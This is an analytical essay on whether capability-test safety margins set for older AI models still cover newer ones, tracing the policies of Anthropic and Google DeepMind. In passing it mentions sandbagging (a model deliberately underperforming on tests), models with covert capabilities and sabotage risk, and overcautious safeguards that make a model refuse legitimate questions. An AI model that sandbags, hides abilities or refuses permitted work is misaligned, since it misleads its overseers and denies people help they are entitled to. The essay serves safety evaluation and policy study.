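# Do safety margins set for older AI models still hold for newer ones?

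## What a safety margin is, and what it means for one to transfer

A safety margin, or buffer, is the gap an AI developer deliberately leaves between a model's test performance and the level of ability the developer considers dangerous. Developers of the most capable models test them for abilities that could contribute to severe harm, such as helping a novice make a biological weapon or breaking into computer networks unaided. A test shows only what the testers managed to get from the model in the time they had. The margin has to be large enough to cover what a determined user may get from the model later, as well as any abilities it gains as the developer keeps improving it.

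Developers set a safety margin based on how much their tests missed in the models they had at the time. Then training methods or tools change, and new models are tested under the old margin. That margin may not be wide enough for them, because the tests could miss more in the new models than they did in the old ones.

### From a test to a decision

Twelve companies published or updated a safety policy for their most capable models in 2025, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, written by more than 100 independent experts. Most such policies define capability thresholds, which are levels of ability that would pose severe risk and call for stronger safeguards. The companies then compare test results with those thresholds, as *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, documents.

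*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025) describes Google DeepMind's view of the steps. The developer first works out who might misuse a model and how. It then sets the capability threshold at the point where access to the model would significantly increase such a person's ability to cause severe harm, compared with existing tools. Because testers cannot let an amateur try to build a bioweapon with the model's help, the developer assembles proxy tasks, such as an exam on synthesising a pathogen that the amateur takes with the model's help. The developer picks a score on these tasks to represent the threshold, tests the model and compares the result with that score.

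If a model scores low, its developer can argue that it lacks the dangerous ability and needs no extra safeguards. Once the model reaches the threshold, the developer can no longer argue this and has to protect the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) from theft. The developer also has to limit misuse by training the model to refuse harmful requests, monitoring its use or restricting access to vetted users.

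All of this depends on the low score being believable. *AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations* (2025), one of several works that recommend caution here, treats test results as lower bounds on what a model can do and advises policymakers to keep conservative safety margins.

### Where a model's abilities come from

Developers first pretrain a model on enormous amounts of text and other data, which gives it broad knowledge. This takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. Post-training is all the training that follows. It includes fine-tuning, which is further training on a smaller, chosen set of examples, and reinforcement learning, in which the developer rewards good outputs and penalises bad ones. Reinforcement learning suits mathematics and programming because a computer can often check the answers. Developers have used it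 to produce reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer.

Developers turn a model into an agent that can carry out tasks by adding a scaffold, a program that gives the model memory, repeated attempts, and tools such as a command line or a web browser. Running the model takes computation, usually counted in tokens, the short pieces of text that a model reads and writes. The inference budget is the amount of computation the model may use on a task. When the budget runs out, the attempt ends, even if the model was close to a solution.

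### What the margin has to cover

Elicitation means trying to bring out a model's full ability in a test. Testers try better prompts, add tools, let the model produce several answers and pick the best, or fine-tune it. The elicitation gap is the difference between the ability they bring out and what a capable user or attacker could bring out. This gap can be large. Shah and colleagues cite two researchers who improved results on a cybersecurity benchmark by up to 20 times, using techniques that included tool use and written-out reasoning. In *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments*, the AI Security Institute (AISI), which tests models for the British government, equates the possible gains from elicitation with those from five to twenty times more training computation.

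Testers can close part of the gap before they apply a margin. METR (2024), in guidelines for eliciting capabilities, separates spurious failures from real ones. If an agent submits its answer unchecked with most of its budget unspent, the failure is spurious, because a reminder in the scaffold would fix it. METR recommends that testers fix such failures or count the runs as successes. If a model reasons wrongly about a difficult technical concept, that appears to be a real failure. METR called these recommendations informed guesses and had not yet confirmed by experiment that failures divide this way. Elicitation also has no natural stopping point, because some further technique will always improve the score. Sandbagging, in which a model performs worse on a test than it can, would widen the gap further.

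The margin also has to last until the next test. Shah and colleagues note that developers cannot run evaluations constantly, so developers set buffers in months or in "effective compute", which is training computation adjusted for better methods. Some of the capability growth between tests comes from the developer's own continued post-training, and some comes from outside. *Frontier Capability Assessments*, a report from the industry body Frontier Model Forum, points out that prompting strategies and tools often improve rapidly after a release, so a model may be able to do things months later that it could not do at launch. The report suggests leaving "buffer room" for this, or giving a test result an expiry date.

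Outsiders may also train the model further. METR (2024), in a companion study of post-training enhancements, names malicious or reckless external actors as a reason for a margin, particularly if someone steals the weights. If the developer publishes the weights, outsiders can train the model without stealing them. The fine-tuning uplift is the gain in ability on a chosen task from such training. Fine-tuning can also require little data. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* mentions researchers who fine-tuned highly capable models on as few as 1,000 examples written by stronger ones.

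### The margin condition

A model stays on the safe side until the next test if

**measured score + elicitation gap + growth + fine-tuning uplift < capability threshold.**

The developer knows the score and has chosen the threshold. It can only estimate the three terms in between, so it uses a fixed margin in their place. The developer adds the margin to the score and checks whether the result is below the threshold. The check is sound if the margin is at least as large as the terms it replaces.

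A safety margin can fail to transfer, as in this invented example. Suppose the threshold is 60 points on some test and the margin is 15. An older model and a newer one both score 42. Suppose also that the weights are secure and nobody outside can fine-tune either model, so the uplift from outside fine-tuning is zero.

| Invented figures, in points | Old generation | New generation |
|---|---|---|
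| Measured score | 42 | 42 |
| Score plus fixed margin of 15 | 57 | 57 |
| Elicitation gap | 8 | 14 |
| Growth before the next test | 5 | 9 |
| True reach (score + gap + growth) | 55 | 65 |
| Threshold | 60 | 60 |

Both models pass at 57. That is the right decision for the old model, with 5 points to spare. But the new model can reach 65, which is over the threshold, and its test result looks the same as the old model's. A margin of 23 would have caught it. The developer could also write this rule as an alert threshold, a test score below the capability threshold that warns that the model may soon reach the capability threshold. A margin of 15 puts the alert threshold at 45, while a margin of 23 puts it at 37, low enough for the new model to have triggered the alert.

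The threshold headroom is the distance from 42 to 60, which is 18 points in both generations. That was enough to cover the old generation's gap and growth, which totaled 13 points, but not the new generation's, which totaled 23. The old margin also depended on the assumption that the weights were secure. If a thief could add 6 points by fine-tuning the old model, its reach would be 61, and the margin would have been too small from the start.

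Adding the terms is a simplification. The sum overstates the danger if a better scaffold helps a fine-tuned model less than it helps the original, and understates it if scaffolding and fine-tuning reinforce each other. The sum also treats each term as a single number, when in practice a developer would have a range.

### How a margin stops transferring

A safety margin transfers if, left unchanged, it still covers the elicitation gap and growth of a newer generation of models. It can fail to transfer because the gap or the growth is larger than before, because the margin's unit has changed meaning, or because the test has saturated.

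**The quantity a margin must cover is growing.** Until recently, most progress came from larger training runs. Since January 2025, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, gains have come increasingly from post-training and from extra computation at the time of use. This shift matters for margins because the effects of pretraining are already in the model when the tester receives it, but each user chooses the scaffold and inference budget. An attacker can therefore choose a better scaffold or a larger budget than the tester did. These choices matter more for models trained to reason with reinforcement learning, because such models can use the extra computation. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), a review of company policies, likewise says that enhancements after training scale much further with reasoning models, because inference computation can often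 be increased to improve their capabilities.

The best evidence that the gap has widened comes from *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, by AISI researchers McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026). They tested three successive models each from Anthropic and OpenAI, released between May 2025 and March 2026, on five benchmarks in software engineering, mathematics, medicine and expert knowledge. Every model had the same scaffold and prompts, and a budget of 5 to 30 million tokens per attempt, which is ten to a thousand times the usual amount. The models could submit answers repeatedly, and summarised their earlier work when it grew too long for their context window. The researchers also used earlier AISI data from two cybersecurity tests. At large budgets, newer models usually performed better, solving harder tasks and solving them more reliably. A test with a small fixed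 budget can therefore miss more of a newer model's ability than of an older one's.

How much more depends on the task. AISI's *More compute, more capability*, a summary of this line of work, reports that raising token budgets from 1 million to 10 million improved performance on software engineering tasks by about 25%. On a medical benchmark, every model stopped improving within its usual budget. Newer models did worse than their predecessors on roughly 10 to 30% of tasks, depending on the test. The widening is therefore a tendency, strongest where an agent can check its own work, so a margin for hacking ability may fail while one for medical advice holds. McFadyen and colleagues deliberately kept their techniques simple, so their gains are a lower bound on what a skilled attacker would find.

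Growth between tests can also speed up. AISI tracks hacking ability by time horizon, the length of task, measured in human working time, that a model can complete with a stated reliability. In November 2025 it estimated that cyber capabilities were doubling every eight months, and by February 2026 it had shortened that estimate to 4.7 months, according to The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack*. Two models from spring 2026 substantially exceeded even the faster trend. If tests are six months apart, the time horizon grows about 1.7-fold between them with an eight-month doubling time and about 2.4-fold with a 4.7-month one. A developer who had used the earlier estimate to size a six-month buffer would have exhausted it before the next test.

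The same margin in test points can represent different amounts of ability, depending on the test and where the scores fall on its scale. Suppose that success rises with ability along an S-shaped (logistic) curve, a common assumption in testing. On a test scored from 0 to 100, the improvement in ability that raises one model's score from 42 to 57 would then raise another's only from 85 to about 91. A 15-point margin is therefore a modest step in ability near the middle of the scale and a very large one near the top. When a developer replaces an old test with a harder one, 15 points represent a different amount of ability again.

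Margins measured in multiples of training computation, such as Anthropic's sixfold buffer, have a different weakness. They track a model's ability only while that ability comes mainly from training computation. Once a developer gets large gains from reinforcement learning or longer reasoning, someone has to estimate how much extra training computation would have produced the same gains, and add that to the multiple. If the estimate is too low, the model can use up much of its margin while the official multiple barely changes.

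Even a margin measured in hours of human work depends on test conditions. When AISI raised the token budget from 2.5 million to 50 million, the estimated time horizon of frontier models on its narrow cyber tasks rose from about 2 hours to about 14. The trend over the preceding year was also about 60% steeper at the larger budget. With a threshold of 10 hours, the same models would be well below it at the smaller budget and already above it at the larger one.

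**The test saturates.** Once a model solves nearly everything in a test, it can improve a lot without its score moving. The longest task in AISI's narrow cyber suite takes a human 12 hours. In 2026 AISI found that two models, Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, succeeded nearly every time on the longest tasks, even when capped at 2.5 million tokens. Without the cap, success rates were so high that AISI could not calculate a time horizon. Saturation also undermines attempts to check the margin. If a model scores 97 out of 100, better elicitation can add at most 3 points, so the elicitation gap looks tiny even if it is large.

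### When a margin is too large

A margin can also become larger than necessary, for instance because testing has improved. Suppose the invented threshold is still 60, but the developer starts testing with much larger budgets. The model now scores 50, the remaining gap is only 3 points, and growth before the next test adds 4. Its true reach is 57, which is below the threshold. But the old margin of 15 puts the estimate at 65, so the developer adds safeguards that the model does not yet need.

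Shah and colleagues describe those safeguards as often costly and as restricting beneficial uses of the model. For example, the model may refuse a biologist's legitimate question, or the biologist may lose access altogether. They also doubt that a developer should always put more effort into elicitation than an attacker would. They consider this probably too conservative and a poor use of effort that could improve safety elsewhere.

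The Frontier Model Forum, by contrast, leans toward testing more models than necessary, because missing a harmful capability is worse than running extra tests. That reasoning is sound for a second round of tests, which may take a few days or a couple of weeks, but it is weaker for restrictions that affect every user for as long as the model is in service. When a model narrowly fails the margin condition, it may therefore be sensible to test the model more thoroughly first, and to add the safeguards if the better test still shows it too close to the threshold.

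### Measuring again

Recalibrating a margin means measuring the gap and the growth again on the new generation of models, then resizing the margin to fit. METR's guidelines include a way to check afterwards whether a margin was right. The evaluators first state that they believe the margin is large enough to cover further elicitation, scale and time. Later, another team tries to improve substantially on their result, and someone compares the performance models reached with what the evaluators projected.

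Developers would rather not repeat this work for every model. The Frontier Model Forum considers it possible to reuse earlier estimates of elicitation gains when a new model is only an incremental improvement, but asks for more extensive experiments when the improvement is large. AISI found that current elicitation methods are often "poorly transferable across models and tasks", which is a reason for care even when the improvement is small. A common shortcut is to pass a new model because it scores below an old one that the developer already judged safe. This reuses the old margin, and comparing the scores will not reveal whether the new model gains more from tools or a larger budget than the old one did.

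*When does capability elicitation bound risk?*, from Redwood Research, recommends rerunning tests periodically as scaffolds and post-training methods advance. This works while the model remains secure on the developer's servers, because the developer can still respond to a bad result. Once the weights are published, the margin has to hold against everyone who works on the model from then on, and Redwood Research doubts that any test team can stand in for the whole machine-learning research community. A later test may still show that the margin was too small, but the developer can no longer recall the model.

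## Anthropic's sixfold buffer and what replaced it

In September 2023 Anthropic (2023), the developer of the Claude models, set a numerical safety margin in version 1.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy. It aimed for tests that would give a warning while a model's effective compute was still a factor of six below the level at which its abilities would worry the company. Anthropic withdrew the number thirteen months later, and by 2026 it had replaced the whole scheme with periodic written judgements about risk.

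### How the buffer worked

Anthropic sorted its safeguards into AI Safety Levels, or ASLs, loosely modelled on the biosafety levels of laboratories that handle dangerous organisms. ASL-2 was the baseline and covered Claude 2, the company's model at the time. A model would need the much stronger ASL-3 safeguards once it could substantially raise the risk of catastrophic misuse, or showed early signs that it could copy itself and survive without human help. Anthropic committed to pause a model's training if it triggered the ASL-3 tests before those safeguards were ready.

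A model keeps improving between tests, and a serious test takes time, so a model could pass a safety threshold before testers detected it. Anthropic therefore planned to test after every fourfold increase in effective compute, even in the middle of a training run, and every three months to catch improvements in fine-tuning and tools. It made the buffer larger than the fourfold interval so that training could continue during testing.

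The two multiples determine how much room was left for anything the tests missed. Suppose a model becomes dangerous at an effective compute of D, so that the tests trigger at D/6. A model just short of that point passes, and its developer can train it up to 4 × D/6, or two-thirds of D, before testing it again. The factor that remains is

**6 ÷ 4 = 1.5.**

Any unmeasured gain worth more than 1.5 times the training computation would then take the model past the danger level before the next test. That factor of 1.5 had to cover the elicitation gap, errors in the tests, and any training done while the tests ran. If effective compute grew by 20% during testing, only a factor of 1.25 would be left. This is the worst case, which a buffer has to allow for. A model that had just triggered the tests would stop with almost the whole sixfold buffer intact.

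AISI estimates that elicitation can add as much capability as five to twenty times more training computation, which is far above a factor of 1.5. To cover that gain, the buffer would have to equal the test interval multiplied by five to twenty.

| Buffer | Test interval | Left for everything the tests miss |
|---|---|---|
| 6x (version 1.0) | 4x | 1.5x |
| 6x | 2x | 3x |
| 20x | 4x | 5x |
| 80x | 4x | 20x |

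Anthropic foresaw part of this problem in version 1.0, writing that higher safety levels might require tests at every twofold increase, or a more conservative buffer to allow for the pace of progress in post-training and elicitation techniques. Testing at every twofold increase would have left a threefold margin, still short of AISI's lower figure. A much larger buffer could have restricted users too early. If effective compute grows ninefold a year, a rate Anthropic later used as an example, a sixfold buffer triggers about ten months before the danger level. An eightyfold buffer triggers about two years before it, and users could spend most of that time under restrictions the model does not yet need.

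The company made a separate allowance for post-training. It classed a model as ASL-3 if it could do something dangerous either immediately or after further post-training that cost less than 1% of its total training cost. For a model that cost $100 million to train, testers would have to consider what someone could achieve with up to $1 million of fine-tuning, scaffolding, tools and prompting. Anthropic expected that a thief could remove a model's trained refusals for less than that. The allowance is weak because it limits what an attacker spends, while the danger depends on how much ability the money buys. Researchers have since measured gains of more than sixfold from some inexpensive post-training techniques.

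The fourfold rule would also miss some of these gains. Anthropic proposed to track effective compute through measures such as how well a model predicts unseen text. A better scaffold does not change that score, so only the tests every three months could detect the resulting gains.

Anthropic also had to turn the sixfold buffer into a test score. For autonomous abilities, it planned tasks that would take a human expert two to eight hours, such as building a simple computer worm or exploiting a database flaw in a web service. A model passed a task if it succeeded once in ten attempts, because the company expected that further work could easily improve a 10% success rate. Each attempt could use about $1,000 of computation, roughly the cost of eight hours of an expert's time. The trigger was passing 50% of the tasks, a threshold Anthropic described as its way of implementing the buffer.

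The policy contained no measurement linking success on half of the tasks to a sixfold margin in effective compute. It listed five placeholder tasks, so a model would have reached the trigger by completing three. In practice, the sixfold margin was a judgement that a model able to do three such tasks was still well short of dangerous.

### Why Anthropic withdrew the number

After a year, Anthropic reviewed how well it had followed version 1.0. The results, listed under October 2024 on its page of policy updates (Anthropic, 2026), include a round of tests that finished three days late. Some tests lacked basic elicitation techniques, such as letting the model produce several answers and keeping the best, or asking it to write out its reasoning. In one domain, Anthropic had not explicitly designed the tests to establish the sixfold buffer. It had no way to predict a buffer with confidence, so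 it relied on observation and rough predictions.

Anthropic considered the risk of substantial under-elicitation low. That may be right, but written-out reasoning was among the techniques behind the large cybersecurity gains that Shah and colleagues cite, so leaving it out of a test could make a significant difference. The company argued that the missing buffer posed minimal risk while abilities improved fairly smoothly with scale, and added that quantitative predictions might become necessary later.

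Version 2.0, which took effect on 15 October 2024, dropped both the sixfold buffer and the 1% allowance. Anthropic explains in the changelog of its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) that specific methods may become outdated as research advances, and that the science of evaluation was not mature enough to predict the precise buffer with confidence. Anthropic was therefore conceding that it could not tell whether a sixfold margin had been enough for the current generation of models or would be enough for the next.

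Anthropic kept the fourfold interval but doubled the three-month one, so it would run a full set of tests after a fourfold increase in effective compute or six months of accumulated post-training improvements. The three-month interval had pushed its teams to test often at the expense of testing well. Google DeepMind had set similar intervals earlier that year. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) measures the six months in calendar time because the company had no metric for the effect of better elicitation. The weakness of a fixed period is that it doesn't account for how quickly post-training methods improve.

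Under versions 2.0 to 2.2, testers had to match the effort they expected from realistic attackers and account for the possibility of someone stealing the weights and fine-tuning the model. They also had to forecast informally whether further training and elicitation would change the results before the next round of testing. In terms of the margin condition, Anthropic had replaced fixed allowances with separate estimates of the elicitation gap, growth and fine-tuning uplift. Unlike a fixed number, such estimates can adapt to a new generation of models, but their quality depends on who makes them, and outsiders have no figure to compare them with.

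Anthropic also now had to make the case that a model was sufficiently far from each capability threshold. If it could not, it would treat the model as having crossed that threshold.

### The precaution for Claude Opus 4

Anthropic applied this rule in May 2025, when it released Claude Opus 4 with ASL-3 safeguards as a precaution. Its tests had not established that the model had reached the threshold for helping people with basic technical backgrounds make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. But Anthropic could not clearly rule this out, as it had done for every earlier model. It kept Claude Sonnet 4, a smaller model, at ASL-2.

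The decision served as a safety margin because the safeguards were in place before anyone had shown that the model was dangerous. Anthropic acted because its experts could not convincingly argue that the model was safe, not because of any multiple of effective compute. This suggests that a margin without a number can still constrain a developer that is willing to admit doubt.

The precaution soon became the norm. Anthropic's *Risk Report: February 2026* lists ASL-3 safeguards for Claude Opus 4.5, Sonnet 4.5, Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6, while the smaller Haiku 4.5 and older models stayed at ASL-2. The safeguards include classifiers, separate models that check conversations for dangerous content as they happen. Anthropic also vets the users it exempts from the classifiers, pays outsiders to find jailbreaks (ways around the safeguards), and protects the model weights from theft.

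Anthropic had narrowed the last of these protections eight days before it released Opus 4. Version 2.2 removed sophisticated insiders from the thieves ASL-3 security had to protect against. Anthropic reasoned that the main biological danger came from large numbers of people having access to an unguarded model, which was more likely to happen through a jailbreak than through theft. It also reasoned that few employees could steal a model anyway. If this reasoning is wrong, an insider could pass on a copy that outsiders can fine-tune, and the margin would have to cover uplift that the security standard assumes won't occur.

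### Risk Reports in place of a buffer

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), a complete rewrite, took effect on 24 February 2026. Anthropic now publishes a Risk Report every three to six months, describing its models' abilities, its safeguards and its view of the remaining risk. Between reports, it publishes a separate analysis if it releases a model it judges "significantly more capable" than any it has already analysed. It does the same within 30 days of deciding that an internal model poses significantly greater risks from misalignment (a model pursuing goals its developer did not intend) or from automated research. The policy sets no numerical threshold for "significantly".

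Besides the schedule, Anthropic changed its earlier commitment to keep the risk from its own models at an acceptable level whatever its competitors did. It now separates what it plans to do alone from what it recommends for the whole industry, and says it cannot commit to following the industry-wide recommendations on its own. It argues that if one developer paused while others went ahead with weak protections, the least careful developers would set the pace. Anthropic still promises to delay development in some circumstances, for instance if it has a highly capable model and clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one.

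The new schedule has the same weakness as the calendar rule. In the current policy, Anthropic illustrates normal progress with a threefold annual increase in computation and a threefold gain in efficiency. Together these increase effective compute ninefold in a year, or threefold in six months. At double that rate of progress, which Anthropic treats as a sign that AI is dramatically accelerating AI research, effective compute would grow 81-fold in a year and ninefold in six months. It could then grow by more than the sixfold buffer of 2023 between two Risk Reports six months apart. Whether anyone examines the models in between depends on what Anthropic judges to be significant.

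Version 3.4, the latest, took effect on 8 July 2026. More changes are due, because Anthropic's 19 October roadmap sets 15 January 2027 as the date for a policy framework on the pace of AI development, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Plans AI Development Pace Framework by Jan. 15, 2027* (2026).

### How the headroom for automated research ran out

The shrinking margin is most clearly documented for AI that does AI research. If models speed up their own development, every other danger can arrive sooner. Under version 2.1 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, from March 2025, a model would cross the lower of two thresholds when it could fully automate the work of an entry-level researcher. Anthropic also kept the two-to-eight-hour software tasks from 2023 as a checkpoint. A model that reached it would get further tests and prompt faster work on safeguards, but would not automatically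 need a higher safety level.

By early 2026 the tests could barely separate the newest model from either mark. The February Risk Report shows that Claude Opus 4.6 solved an average of 21.24 out of 45 problems, or 47%, in the hard part of SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real software repairs. The tasks used in 2023 were different, but the scoring rule was also more generous. A model passed a task if it succeeded at least once in ten attempts, so its score could only equal or exceed its average. Under that rule, Opus 4.6 may well have passed the old 50% trigger on these problems.

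Opus 4.6 also scored close to the maximum on most tasks in one of Anthropic's internal research suites. In another, it scored 0.613. Its designer had judged that a model scoring below 0.6 could not be equivalent to an entry-level researcher, so the suite could no longer be used to rule out that equivalence.

Anthropic then asked 16 of its staff whether, given three months of improvements to scaffolding and tools, Opus 4.6 would more likely than not be able to replace an entry-level researcher. None thought so. They pointed out that the model could not manage an ambiguous task over a week and lacked the context to set priorities. The three months are a safety margin, which now depends on employees' forecasts about their own tools. The sample is also small. If 17% of all technical staff had thought the model could replace such a researcher, a random sample of 16 would still have included none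 of them about one time in twenty.

METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* concluded that the February report did not adequately support its claim of very low risk. Because the tests were saturated, the case rested mainly on the survey. Anthropic had acknowledged the problem on 10 February, writing that ruling out the entry-level threshold was becoming increasingly difficult and required more subjective assessments than it would like. It had already said so in the system cards (the reports that accompany a new model) for Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6. In response, it wrote a report on the risk of sabotage for each new model clearly more capable than Opus 4.5, without waiting for proof that the model had crossed the threshold.

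Two weeks later, version 3.0 replaced the entry-level threshold with a higher one, which a model reaches when it can fully automate, or dramatically accelerate, the work of large, top-tier research teams. Anthropic argued that even a model that roughly matched entry-level researchers on well-defined tasks would still be far from this. That is plausible, and the higher threshold may describe the real danger better. But the change increased the distance between the model and the threshold without any change in the model. Anthropic writes in version 3.4 that it may be sensible to add earlier or more easily measured thresholds with milder requirements, which would be alert thresholds of the kind it had given up.

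Anthropic clarified the new threshold in April and revised it in July, and wrote that it had "proven difficult to operationalize". Under the July wording, the threshold is met only if the company observes or expects a doubling in the rate of AI progress that is plausibly due in large part to automation. If AI tools only offset a slowdown elsewhere and progress stayed level, the threshold would not be met, however large their contribution.

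The August Risk Report still placed Anthropic's models below the threshold, but with less confidence. Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026) reports that Claude was writing a "large majority" of the code going into the company's products, and that AI had made its research significantly faster, though in Anthropic's view not yet twice as fast. Anthropic's most concrete task-based tests had begun to saturate. In November, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risk from the mid-July models had been low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

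Five days after that review, Anthropic announced that it had met the threshold. In its filing, the company based this decision on the models it expected to build and the speed of its progress, not on anything its existing models had shown (Zinner, 2026, *Derived from Lagging Indicators*). The day before the announcement, Anthropic had placed its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, below the threshold in the model's system card, but had called the assessment uncertain. The decision resembles the original idea of the buffer, since Anthropic acted before a model had demonstrably reached the danger level, but this time no rule set how far ahead it should act. METR's finding suggests that it may have acted some months late.

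### Candour or a lost commitment

On a charitable reading of these revisions, Anthropic stopped claiming a precision it never had. No measurement supported the factor of six, Anthropic had not designed all its tests to deliver it, and a remainder of 1.5 could not have absorbed the elicitation gains that others have measured. A false number can do harm because readers mistake it for protection. Anthropic also argues that tests fixed in advance may miss new risks or prove too cautious. When Anthropic (2026) announced version 3.0, it said the rewrite would make its decisions more transparent and accountable, and the Risk Reports do contain far more evidence than a pass mark would. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz likes that the August report covers both the absolute risk and the risk Anthropic adds to that from other developers. He objects, however, that Anthropic concedes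 versions of his criticisms at several points without changing its conclusions.

On the opposing reading, Anthropic gave up a commitment that others could hold it to. The three-day delay in 2024 shows the value of a fixed rule, because Anthropic could recognise the breach and felt obliged to disclose it. It is hard to imagine the company similarly admitting that it had misjudged whether a model was "significantly" more capable. Outside reviewers can make up for part of the loss, but they too depend on Anthropic. *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) gives METR's main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it could help other developers move faster. Mowshowitz also notes that Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps oversee the company, had not used its power to request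 an external review of the August report.

Both readings have merit because version 1.0 combined two kinds of number. The sixfold buffer was an estimate of how far off the tests could be, and Anthropic was right to drop it because it could not support the estimate. The fourfold interval was a rule about when to test. Anthropic could apply it without knowing how much the tests missed, as long as it tracked effective compute consistently, and it still makes rough comparisons of that sort to monitor its pace of progress. The case against the buffer is therefore a weak reason to drop the interval too. The three-to-six-month deadline for Risk Reports can still be checked, and Anthropic met it in August, but the deadline does not guarantee a safety margin of any particular size.

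### From inability to safeguards

All of these margins supported the argument that a model is safe because it cannot do the dangerous thing. In early 2025 Buck Shlegeris, who leads Redwood Research, forecast that this kind of argument would soon fail. He was right within months about weapons that amateurs might make with a model's help, as Anthropic could no longer make the argument for Claude Opus 4. In April 2026 Anthropic limited access to Claude Mythos Preview because of its hacking abilities.

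In other areas, Anthropic continued to argue that its models lacked the abilities needed to cause serious harm. It relied on this argument for automated research until November 2026. It also still relied on it for novel chemical and biological weapons when it released Claude Mythos 5 in June, although it called this "a much less clear judgment" than for earlier models and thought that the model without safeguards could significantly help well-resourced attackers. On misalignment, Anthropic's *Risk Report: August 2026* first claims that models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, then adds claims about their motives and about the measures that would limit the harm. Anthropic lists as a limitation that relevant abilities might change suddenly with scale, whereas in 2024 it had defended its lack of a buffer by saying that abilities were improving smoothly.

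The forecast was therefore right about the direction but early for some of the dangers. As it becomes harder to argue that models are safe because they lack dangerous abilities, more depends on whether the safeguards work. Amodei (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, argues in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that whether someone can use an AI system for a cyberattack or a biological weapon depends on the safeguards its developers build and how they test them.

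Safeguards can also fall short without anyone noticing. In its August report, Anthropic disclosed a gap in its classifiers that had gone undiscovered for eleven months, according to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a post on the security blog ai.rud.is. As a result, the company had to revise its earlier assessment of the risk from known chemical and biological weapons. Even a large margin in a capability test would not have revealed the gap, because by then Anthropic was no longer relying on the models' lack of capability.

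Eadicicco (2026) reports in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* that on 30 November 2026 Anthropic paused the general release of new advanced models so that its safety and security measures could catch up. In version 1.0 the company had promised to pause scaling, delay deployment, or both, if safeguards fell behind. A pause in general release keeps a new model away from outside attackers, but it does less about automated research, which takes place inside the company.

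## Google DeepMind's adjustable alert thresholds

Google DeepMind, which develops the Gemini models, adopted a sixfold buffer in May 2024, eight months after Anthropic. It dropped the number within a year, as Anthropic did. But DeepMind kept an alert threshold below each danger level and allowed itself to move that threshold if progress made the buffer too small. In principle, this is a good way to handle a margin that no longer holds for newer models, provided that someone notices the problem in time.

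### How the alert works

DeepMind calls its capability thresholds Critical Capability Levels, or CCLs. It tests for them with "early warning evaluations" and sets an alert threshold to flag when a model may reach a CCL before the next round of tests. When a model triggers the alert, the company examines the model more closely and plans safeguards.

Under version 1.0 of its *Frontier Safety Framework*, Google DeepMind aimed to test its models after every sixfold increase in effective compute and every three months of fine-tuning progress. It wanted to be confident that a model would pass the tests before it came within a sixfold increase in effective compute, or three months of fine-tuning progress, of a critical capability level (CCL). If a model passed before safeguards were ready, DeepMind would pause development or deployment, or take further steps such as running more precise tests.

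A sixfold buffer with a sixfold testing interval leaves a factor of 6 ÷ 6 = 1, which is no margin for anything the tests miss. (Anthropic's fourfold interval left a factor of 1.5.) Suppose a model is just over six times short of the CCL and doesn't trigger the alert. DeepMind tests it again after another sixfold increase, when it should be just below the CCL. That is in time only if the first test missed nothing. DeepMind dealt with elicitation separately, by treating any abilities that would result from reasonably foreseeable fine-tuning and scaffolding as the model's own. Because the buffer had no room for those abilities, the testers had to bring them out or allow for them in the test design.

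A model could also pass the CCL before either interval runs out, because gains from compute and fine-tuning combine. A model that needs seven times its current effective compute to reach the CCL would need only 1.4 times as much after a fivefold increase. Two months of fine-tuning would then take it past the CCL if they were worth more than that remaining factor of 1.4.

### From fixed intervals to a movable threshold

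DeepMind removed both intervals in February 2025. Under version 2.0 of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2025), the company would test its most powerful models "regularly", and could test more often or adjust the alert threshold if the rate of progress suggested that the buffer was no longer adequate. The policy doesn't require DeepMind to adjust the threshold, and it contains no measurement that would show when the buffer had become too small.

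Under version 3.0 of its *Frontier Safety Framework* (September 2025), Google DeepMind assesses a new frontier model before its first external release, and assesses later versions if they have meaningful new abilities or perform materially better. This avoids retesting a model that hasn't changed, but it also makes the buffer harder to size, because the alert has to come before the next assessment and nobody knows when that will be.

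In April 2026, version 3.1 of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) added a second kind of adjustment. If a model reaches the alert threshold but DeepMind judges that the risk is acceptable and the model is still far from the CCL, the company may update the threshold "to ensure the safety buffer remains appropriate". This would probably mean raising the threshold, since the alert came too early.

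| Version | When DeepMind tests | What it may do with the alert threshold |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0, May 2024 | Every 6x in effective compute and every 3 months of fine-tuning progress | No provision for moving it |
| 2.0, February 2025 | Regularly | Adjust it if progress makes the buffer inadequate |
| 3.0, September 2025 | At first external release, then after material gains | The same |
| 3.1, April 2026 | The same, with checks for material gains after post-training runs | Also update it after an alert, if the model is still distant from the CCL |

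Raising an alert threshold can be reasonable, because an alert that every new model triggers soon stops being informative. But a developer under pressure to release a model could raise the threshold whenever a model reached it. DeepMind could address this concern by publishing the old threshold, the new one and the reason for the change, but version 3.1 doesn't commit it to doing so. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, an outside commentary, describes the update as an improvement overall but criticises the framework's continued reliance on internal judgement with limited external accountability.

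The wording also leaves the size of the buffer unclear. In its glossary, DeepMind describes alert thresholds as set "marginally earlier than our CCLs", although they are supposed to cover all capability growth until the next assessment. A small buffer is enough only if models improve slowly or DeepMind tests them often.

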